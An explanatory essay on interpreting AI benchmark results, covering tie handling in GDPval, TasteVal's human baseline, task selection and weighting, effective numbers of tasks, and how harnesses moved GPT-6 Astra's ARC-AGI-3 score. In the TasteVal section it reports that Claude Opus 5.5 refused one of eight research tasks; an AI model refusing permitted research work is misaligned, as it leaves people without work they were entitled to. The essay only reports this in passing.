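GPT-5.5 would be at parity only if about 70% of all comparisons were ties. That share would be extraordinary, so we can safely conclude that its work won more often than it lost. Claude Opus 4.1 was below parity in 2025 whatever the share of ties, because parity requires wins and ties together to make up at least 50% of comparisons. If 20% of its comparisons were ties, it won 27.6% and lost 52.4%, or nearly two losses for every win, which is much less close than "almost half" suggests.

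If each tie counted as half a win, parity would be 50% however many ties there were. Reporting the win rate separately from wins plus ties also helps, because readers can then work out the share of ties by subtraction. The public GDPval leaderboard does this, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### Why the preferred document can be the costlier one

A model above parity may still be a bad replacement for the expert, because graders choose the better document overall, and their choice doesn't show how bad that document's worst mistake is.

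Suppose a company has a model draft 100 contracts, and graders prefer 85 of them to a lawyer's versions. Each of those 85 is worth $200 more to the company than the lawyer's draft would have been, a gain of $17,000. But one of the preferred drafts, though clear and well organised, lacks a clause limiting the company's liability, and the omission later costs $50,000. The company has lost money overall, even though the model had an 85% win rate.

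A grader could easily miss such an error. On average, graders took 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task that would take an expert 404 minutes to do. That leaves little time to redo the calculations or check every source.

Patwardhan and colleagues examined how serious GPT-5's failures were by asking other experts to rate its work on tasks it had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In roughly another 26%, the raters judged the work unfit for use. In nearly half, they judged it usable but weaker than the expert's. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better.

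This is useful, but it covers only the losses. The ratings don't show how often a winning document contained a serious error, and there are no matching ratings for the experts' own documents. Lawyers also leave out clauses, and without knowing how often they do, readers can't tell whether a 3% rate of catastrophic failures among a model's losses is alarming or quite good.

### What the tasks left out, and experts who use AI

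The GDPval team call their benchmark an initial cut of knowledge work, with 44 occupations and 30 tasks for each. They acknowledge that it excludes manual work, and tasks that need much tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. In the abstract of the conference version, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark's tasks "knowledge-work tasks", a qualification missing from the 2025 abstract.

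GDPval's requests also contain everything the model needs, whereas working out what a client wants can be a large part of a real job. To test how much this mattered, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An experienced employee would already know much of that context, so the full-length requests remove one of the expert's main advantages.

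The experts' tools matter as well, and deciding which tools to allow has become harder as professionals have taken up AI themselves. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the 220 public tasks and compared its work with that of experts working without AI and experts using it. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The assisted experts also finished about 23% sooner.

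Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the judge in that study. Its verdicts on whether GLM 5.2 had at least tied matched those of human experts in 23 of the 32 comparisons the researchers checked. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a halving is large enough to take seriously.

The right expert to compare against depends on the claim. An employer deciding whether to automate a job should compare the model with the staff it would replace, who probably use AI already. Someone asking whether a system has human-level ability should compare it with people working alone, because otherwise the comparison is partly with other AI models. A company that wants an impressive number will prefer the unassisted expert in both cases.

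### TasteVal: a harder bar

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) set a more demanding bar. It is meant to measure how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested designs the experiments, and a separate AI coding agent, the same for all participants, runs them. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours on one high-end GPU and 120 hours overall.

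The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert then worked for 67 hours. The average human attempt cost $9,123, based on a salary of $119 an hour plus computing costs.

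The bar on each task was the best human attempt. This is a lower bar than "the best of 24 experts", because the experts were divided among eight tasks, about three to each. If attempts vary at random, the best of n falls, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up the distribution. The best of three is therefore around the 75th percentile of such experts, while the best of 24 would be around the 96th. The comparison still favours people, because their best attempt is compared with a model's average over six attempts.

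Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but by an uncertain margin. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was 1.6, with an interval from 0.77 to 3.02, which does not rule out that the experts were better.

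The choice of measure matters here too. The more impressive figure is that Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts, but in the same attempts its final results were only 14% further above a naive starting solution than theirs. However, an average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt, and the model might have done even better with an equal budget.

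The comparison has other weak points. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data rather than a failure. The tasks also come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen. Still, the drop resembles GPT-5's decline on the shortened GDPval requests.

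### The case for a rough baseline

TasteVal's human attempts cost a total of about $219,000, based on the average cost Jaffe and Sherburn give. Most research groups can't afford that. They could fairly reply that hardly any comparisons would be made if all had to meet this standard, and that a rough baseline is better than none.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with an AI coding assistant and a loose limit of four hours. Two people can't represent a profession, and *AppSci-Bench* treats their attempts only as points of comparison. But human and AI scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across the tasks. This suggests that a low AI score often reflected a hard task more than a weakness peculiar to AI, which the AI scores alone could not have shown.

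In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how original they were, and they classified the human experts' submissions in the same way. No submission from either group contained a newly invented component. Without the human comparison, the AI result would look like strong evidence that AI models can only recombine what people have already discovered.

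A rough baseline does harm when people leave its limits out of the claim. The Atari tester's average score was a reasonable bar until people called beating it "superhuman". "Better than two people who had four hours and an AI assistant" is a modest but informative claim, and it becomes misleading only when somebody shortens it to "better than humans".

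## Checking which tasks were counted and how they were added up

A sound comparison with an expert shows how well a system did on one task. To claim that the system matches experts on 70% of tasks, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results. Either decision can change the percentage by more than a new model would.

### Sampling from a defined population

If a model passes 140 of 200 tasks, the 70% describes those 200. It estimates the pass rate on a larger set of tasks, called the population, only if the testers drew the 200 from that set and gave every task in it a known chance of selection. Pollsters try to do this with voters. For a random sample of 200, a 70% pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That margin accounts for chance differences between samples, but not for tasks that the testers could never have drawn.

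Nobody has a list of all tasks, and people don't agree on what counts as one task. Preparing a company's accounts could be one task or three hundred. Researchers therefore borrow lists made for other purposes. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped the mainly digital occupations in the US government's catalogue into 55 fields. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) considered the same kind of catalogue but chose the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, because they suited remote freelance work better.

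The choice of list affects how broad a test appears. According to Sun and colleagues, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields, the Remote Labor Index covers 14, and 16 major benchmarks together miss 13. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, which is less impressive than it sounds because its designers drew up the list themselves and then collected tasks to fill it.

Without a list of what it should cover, a test tends to contain whatever tasks were readily available. Many of Gato's tasks were DM Lab mazes, mainly because DM Lab came with so many levels.

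### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs no list, in a paper called *Universal Intelligence*. They counted every environment that a computer could simulate, where an environment is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. An agent's intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up:

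Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count the most, and the infinite sum stays finite.

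But nobody can compute the weights. Writing a program that produces an environment shows that K is at most the length of that program. Showing that no shorter program produces it is much harder, because some shorter programs run forever and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

No program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it inside a second program that goes through all environments in order and outputs the first one with a K above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long. That would be a contradiction, because a K above a million bits means that every program that produces the environment is longer than a million bits.

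K also depends on the programming language. In a language with chess as a built-in command, chess would be a very simple environment, so it would count heavily. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this dependence makes the measure entirely subjective.

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the weights would not match what most people mean by general capability. A realistic simulation of a hospital or a law firm would need an enormous program, so it would count for practically nothing compared with a trivial guessing game. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to do well across all the simple environments would have to be a very good learner. That is a fair defence of the measure as a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much each of 200 tasks should count. In practice nearly everyone chooses to weight tasks equally, usually without defending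 that choice.

### What gets into a test

Test designers need tasks they can hand over in a file and mark afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues dropped Upwork categories that involve physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped categories their online grading platform couldn't handle, such as back-end software development. This left 43 of the 64 categories, and the finished test covers 23. The test also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues. The researchers warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work the test omits.

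Sun and colleagues were stricter about marking. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing role-playing game, because software can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's, but not "Design an RPG game with monsters", because nobody can check the result objectively. They sent a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to mark it was to have a model judge whether the result looked correct.

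Choosing tasks that are easy to mark probably favours AI systems. When software can mark a task automatically, a developer can have a model attempt it millions of times and reinforce whatever works. Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers. But the choice of tasks doesn't always favour AI systems. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end development, which models do well, and this probably lowered their scores.

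Selection can also make a test harder than the work it resembles. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 short questions at roughly PhD level, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its developers invited experts to submit questions, tried each one on AI models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the models failed to answer about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions correctly, and reviewers chose 2,500 of these.

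When the exam came out in January 2025, the best of the five models its developers tested scored 8.3%. That score greatly understates the share of experts' questions the model could answer, because the exam left out nearly everything the models could do. Roughly four out of five submissions had failed to stump them.

This effect fades as models improve, because the developers removed only the questions that models could answer at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% for that model with tools. The other kind of selection remains, since all the questions have short, easily verified answers. The exam's developers wrote that even high accuracy would not by itself suggest AGI.

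How much can the mix of tasks matter? Take a model that succeeds at 90% of easily checked tasks and 30% of all others. If 80% of the work in some population is easy to check, the model's overall success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If only 20% is easy to check, the rate is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

A benchmark containing only easily checked tasks would give 90% in both cases. Adding another thousand such tasks would make the 90% more precise but no closer to 78% or 42%. It would be much more useful to test some of the other tasks, even with slow and imperfect human marking, and publish the two rates separately. Readers could then weight the rates by the mix of tasks in their own work.

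### Three tests of professional work

In 2026 three tests of professional work gave very different results, so a reader could pick whichever number suited their argument. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam.

| | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | GDPx |
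|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 240 projects, mostly past jobs by Upwork freelancers | about 1,500 tasks, based on projects that experts had completed | tasks from 14 specialist data companies |
| Typical size | median of 11.5 hours for a person | hours to weeks for a person | time limit of 8 hours for the AI |
| Rule for success | a reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's | full credit on every check, or an average that includes partial credit | pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others |
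| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 59.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | – | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | – | – |

Much of the gap between 41.3% and 12% comes from comparing two different models. The 41.3% is Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, while the 12% is Claude Opus 5.5's score on GDPx, whose results came out a week before Fable 5.2 did. Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so its scores on the two tests are about 9 points apart rather than 29.

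The rule for success explains much of the high figure for Agents' Last Exam. Most of its tasks first require the work to meet a condition, such as a machine tool's programmed path causing no collision. Work that fails the condition gets zero, and the rest gets a quality score between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues report both the average score and the full-pass rate, which is the share of tasks that earned full credit.

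A model's full-pass rate can be far below its average score. In their results, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Fable 5 had a full-pass rate of 22.0%, but its average score across the three difficulty levels works out to about 40%. OpenAI doesn't state its scoring rule, but the 48.7% it lists for Fable 5 is much closer to the average score than to the full-pass rate. Astra's 59.3% therefore probably includes partial credit, and we shouldn't read it as the share of tasks that Astra completed.

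A single percentage for the whole exam also depends on how many tasks came from each difficulty group. In Sun and colleagues' main results, the strongest combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest.

The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. Even a beautiful animation scores zero if its file won't open, just as a client would reject it. In 2025, about 18% of the AI deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues examined had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete.

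The graders reached the same verdict 94.4% of the time, but this is almost no evidence that they could agree on which work deserved to pass. The best system at the time passed only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. Whether graders can agree on which work should pass matters far more now that a model passes 41.3%, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. Their graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict.

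Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is some of the best evidence of progress in this area. The 240 projects and the pass rule stayed the same, so most doubts about how well the projects represent other work apply equally to both figures.

The source of GDPx's tasks is the most likely explanation for its low scores. The tasks take place in simulated workplaces where the AI has to find the relevant information for itself, unlike in GDPval. According to Under30CEO, a finance task puts the model inside a mock private-equity deal with about 2,000 files. The task suppliers may also have had an incentive to pick hard tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) describes them as start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and tasks that models already handle well do little to promote new training data.

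SemiAnalysis did not aim to represent all work either. It left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects early AI revenue to come from other fields.

According to menow.fr, the 12% is an average over 11 equally weighted fields, marked pass-or-fail or continuously depending on the field, and each figure is an average over three attempts. Both of those articles instead treat the 12% as the share of the work that the model completed. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Leaving out both fields raises Opus 5.5's average only from 12% to 12 × 11 ÷ 9, or 14.7%.

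Leaving out other fields changes the ranking. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Tamindir reports that Astra moves from third place to first when these three fields are left out. A customer who will use the model with its filters on should probably count these fields, but someone asking what the model can do should leave them out or test the model without filters.

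Weighting by money instead of counting projects can also reverse a ranking. In the first Remote Labor Index results, Grok 4 completed five projects (2.1%) and GPT-5 completed four (1.7%). But Grok 4's five had cost clients $858, and GPT-5's four had cost $1,180. With so few successes, neither ranking means much. Even with hundreds of successes, the two rankings would measure different things, because half the projects cost $200 or less and a few cost over $10,000.

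### Large gains beside a flat average

On OpenAI's launch page, Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every row that gives a score for both. It more than doubled Sol's score on some tests, including AutomationBench, which covers business workflows (41.4% against 18.1%), and a test of scientific work at the computer (64.6% against 22.4%). But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent testing company calculates from several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

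These results are compatible. If an index gives ten tests equal weight, a 23-point gain on one of them adds 2.3 points to the total, and small losses on the others can cancel it. If the index leaves that test out, the gain adds nothing. Readers can't tell from a total of 61.2 which of these happened.

The developer decides which rows to print in a launch table, and will know which tests its new model improved on. The rows are therefore not a sample from any population, and counting those that went up is weak evidence of broad improvement. OpenAI did print the index, although three of Anthropic's models ranked above Astra on it. The index is better protected against this kind of selection because another company chose its contents, though that company also had to decide what to include and how much each part should count.

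Points on different tests also aren't worth the same. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Sol already had 94.6%, so Astra could gain at most 5.4 points. It gained 1.4, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. In a composite, this counts as a very small improvement compared with a 23-point gain on AutomationBench. It may well be a small improvement, but the points alone can't establish that.

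### Overlapping tasks

Adding tasks to a test gives more information only if the tasks are different enough from each other. A pupil who can add 14 and 23 can almost certainly add 15 and 22, so a test with both sums is hardly better than a test with one.

The effective number of tasks measures this. It is the number of independent tasks that would give as much information about the average as the overlapping ones do. For n tasks in equal groups of m, with tasks in different groups unrelated, it is

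effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two tasks in the same group. A correlation of 0 means that the result on one task is no help in predicting the result on another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray by chance. If m results each have variance s² and any two have correlation r, their average has variance (s² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)r). The average of k independent results has variance s² ÷ k. Setting the two variances equal gives k = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) for a single group, and adding up k across the groups gives the formula above. Survey statisticians use the same correction when a survey interviews several people from each household.

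Gato's training included 254 DM Lab tasks. They form one group, so n and m are both 254. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is

254 ÷ (1 + 253 × 0.5) = 254 ÷ 127.5 ≈ 2

The 254 mazes carry about as much information as two unrelated tasks. Adding a thousand more mazes would hardly help, because the effective number of tasks can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and it makes the mazes worth about two tasks. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth nearly ten, and with 0.9 only slightly more than one. These figures apply when the mazes are treated as a sample of everything Gato might do. Somebody who wants to know how well Gato explores DM Lab mazes in particular can learn something from every level.

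Larger and more varied benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Agents' Last Exam includes 18 versions of one machining task, which share a marking program but use different workpieces. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the 18 versions would provide about as much information as two independent tasks. At the same correlation within groups, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 50 groups of 20 would be equivalent to about 95 independent tasks. For a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error would then be about 10 percentage points, instead of the 3 expected from 1,000 independent tasks.

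A developer can stop a large group of similar tasks from dominating the result by averaging within each group first and then averaging the groups. Averaging this way doesn't add any information beyond what the tasks already contain.

### Thresholds and averages

The simplest way to combine test results is to count how many pass some threshold. This discards a lot of information and can rank the weaker system higher.

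In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, each task is scored from 0% to 100%, with a pass mark of 50%. System A scores 51% on nine tasks and 0% on the tenth. System B scores 95% on four tasks and 49% on the other six.

| | Tasks at 50% or above | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 45.9% |
| System B | 4 | 67.4% |

A looks more than twice as good as B by the count, but B has a much higher average. Almost anyone would choose B, since it is only 2 points worse than A on at least five tasks and far better on the rest. A leads in the count only if the pass mark falls within a very narrow range. If the mark is 49%, B passes all ten tasks and A passes nine. If it is 52%, B passes four and A passes none.

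A milder version of this happened on the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.5 fully passed more of them when it ran in Codex (38.1%) than in ALE-Claw (32.8%), a simpler program that Sun and colleagues wrote. But its average score was lower in Codex (64.7%) than in ALE-Claw (67.4%). The gap in full passes is only three or four tasks out of 67, so neither program is clearly better, yet a company could truthfully advertise either one as the winner by choosing which measure to report.

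A count is sometimes a better choice than an average. If one wrong figure makes a tax return useless, giving it 90% credit makes no sense, and the client needs a count of flawless returns. Averages can also hide total failures, as with the Atari agents. Scores of 5,000% of human level in one game and 0% in nine others average 500%.

A threshold makes sense when it marks a real difference in value, such as whether a client would accept the work. Half of an expert's score on a simulated maze doesn't mark such a difference, so it is best to publish the number of tasks passed at every threshold, as DeepMind did in its chart for Gato, along with the individual scores.

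### Success rates that depend on the type of task

Even a well-chosen average can be the wrong figure for every particular use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help. In October the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. News reports led with the 46%, but the rate was 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

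Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. A manager whose team writes serving code should expect a success rate much closer to 25% than to 46%.

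The average can also change over time because the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI doesn't give the share of each type, so the mix in this example is invented. Researchers give their agents only two types of task: monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and serving code, with a 25% success rate. If the overall rate is 46%, about 39% of the tasks are monitoring. Raising that share to 60% would lift the overall rate to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

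According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks the agents are good at, which would exaggerate the improvement. They may also have trusted better agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by running the March and October agents on one fixed set of tasks, or by calculating both months' averages with the same mix of tasks.

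### Long tasks made of many steps

A high success rate on short tasks may also say little about long ones. If a job has ten steps, all ten must succeed, and an agent has an 85% chance at each regardless of the others, its chance of finishing the job is

0.85^10 ≈ 0.20, or 20%

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish about 60% of ten-step jobs, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish about 90%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore make a large difference to long jobs. To finish 85% of ten-step jobs, an agent would need to succeed at about 98.4% of steps.

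This calculation, popular with sceptics, assumes that the steps are independent, which they seldom are. Whether an agent has understood the job can affect its success on every step. In the extreme case where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the chance of finishing is 85%. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed job.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the assumption was too pessimistic for its research tasks. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, agents that completed 46% of the shorter ones would complete 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the longer ones. They actually completed 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. This is only a rough check, because researchers may have chosen their long tasks more carefully, but the actual rate was higher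 than the calculated one in both months.

Agents can also fail at long tasks for reasons that don't show up in any single step. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 46 lengthy computer tasks, including reproducing scientific experiments and writing software. Many of the agents' individual steps were sound, but they often failed because they could not keep making progress, check that they had finished, or complete the work within the budget. An agent could have all three weaknesses and still score 99% on a test of separate steps.

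## Checking the conditions of the test

The same model can score differently depending on its harness, the software that feeds it the task, keeps a record of events and provides any tools. GPT-5.5's average score on Agents' Last Exam differed by almost 3 points between two harnesses. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Scores can also depend on how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, how the testers word its instructions, and whether its training data included the questions.

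### The games and their human baseline

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge should not help much. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 that are guarded more closely, for an annual competition.

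To see how well people do on the games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They saw each game once, without practice. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The foundation revised or dropped any game that failed this rule, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is true by construction. A typical person doesn't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

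The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This leaves out players who got stuck, so the baseline is a higher standard than a typical player's performance. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of moves, but found that one lucky early choice could then decide a score.

A system's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency:

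level score = (baseline moves ÷ system's moves)²

If the baseline is 20 moves, a system that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 4%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and beating the baseline adds a small, capped bonus. So a total of 62.7% does not mean that the system won 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

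### Twelve scores for one model

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
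| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Effort affected scores greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the other. Astra scored 34 points more with the other harness at no effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, but the 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, far more than the $13 or so per game attempted, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid human testers.

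With the standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be a real effect or partly luck, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several. For the same reason, the 99.9% score at high effort is no evidence that high effort beats max, which scored 98.6%. The gap between the harnesses is much less likely to be luck, because it is large at all six reasoning levels.

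In its max-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human testers may have had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game solved and had limited time, so quick experiments made sense. A model can reason at length before each move, and only the move counts. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, so long deliberation can't be the main reason for its high scores.

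### What the second harness preserves

The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had found in July that these two features made a large difference to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

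The player also lost its earlier moves, because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 pictures. If a late level took 50 moves, the first of them had been deleted by the end.

Bigio and Sanders switched on retained reasoning and compaction, both available in OpenAI's API. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol now solved all six levels.

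The scoring formula probably increased the effect. A player who forgets what a button does has to press it again, which adds a move, and a player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline loses three quarters of the marks for that level.

### Comparing like with like

OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives it a score of 99.9%, beside 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness and Sol with the standard one. Many news outlets repeated the scores without the footnote, including The Next Web, which corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

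When both models use the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. Of the 92 points between 99.9% and 7.8%, the change of model accounts for about 55 and the change of harness for about 37. This split depends on which change is counted first. If Sol had also taken the semi-private test with the second harness, its score might well have risen, and the change of model would then have accounted for a different number of points.

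An eightfold improvement in one generation is still remarkable, and the article's headline overstates the harness's contribution. Sol had much the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3%, on the public games. The harness let Astra remember conclusions that it had to reach itself.

The July result led to another uneven comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score came from the official leaderboard, with the standard harness and different games. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 at only one effort level because time was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

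A reader also can't correct for the different games, because ARC Prize's accounts of them conflict. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The choice of harness could easily have reversed the ranking. Opus 5 scored 30.2% but later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, The Next Web reported.

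### A common interface, or the one people use?

ARC Prize has good reason to distrust special harnesses, because a programmer can build the solution into one. While developing the benchmark, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness had evidently supplied a strategy that worked only in some games.

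In the extreme case, a harness can replay a human player's moves. ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on every public game, to show how little such a score means. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a score of 95.3% for an agent harness with as much human know-how built in as possible.

Using the same minimal interface for every model avoids this problem and lets researchers compare models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this interface, without a helper designed for the task.

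OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. Even a plain harness involves choices about memory and settings, and these may suit one company's models better than another's. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products ChatGPT and Codex retain it, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a system that hardly anyone uses.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all of a company's API users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result, labelled separately.

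That is a sensible outcome, because the two harnesses suit different claims. The common interface is better for ranking models, though it can still penalise those that depend on retained reasoning. The second harness seems fairer for testing the claim that Astra learns new games as efficiently as people do. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, and wiping a person's memory after every move would make the test unfair. Any OpenAI customer can use the adapter's features, which are documented, although Live Science called the adapter inaccessible to rival developers.

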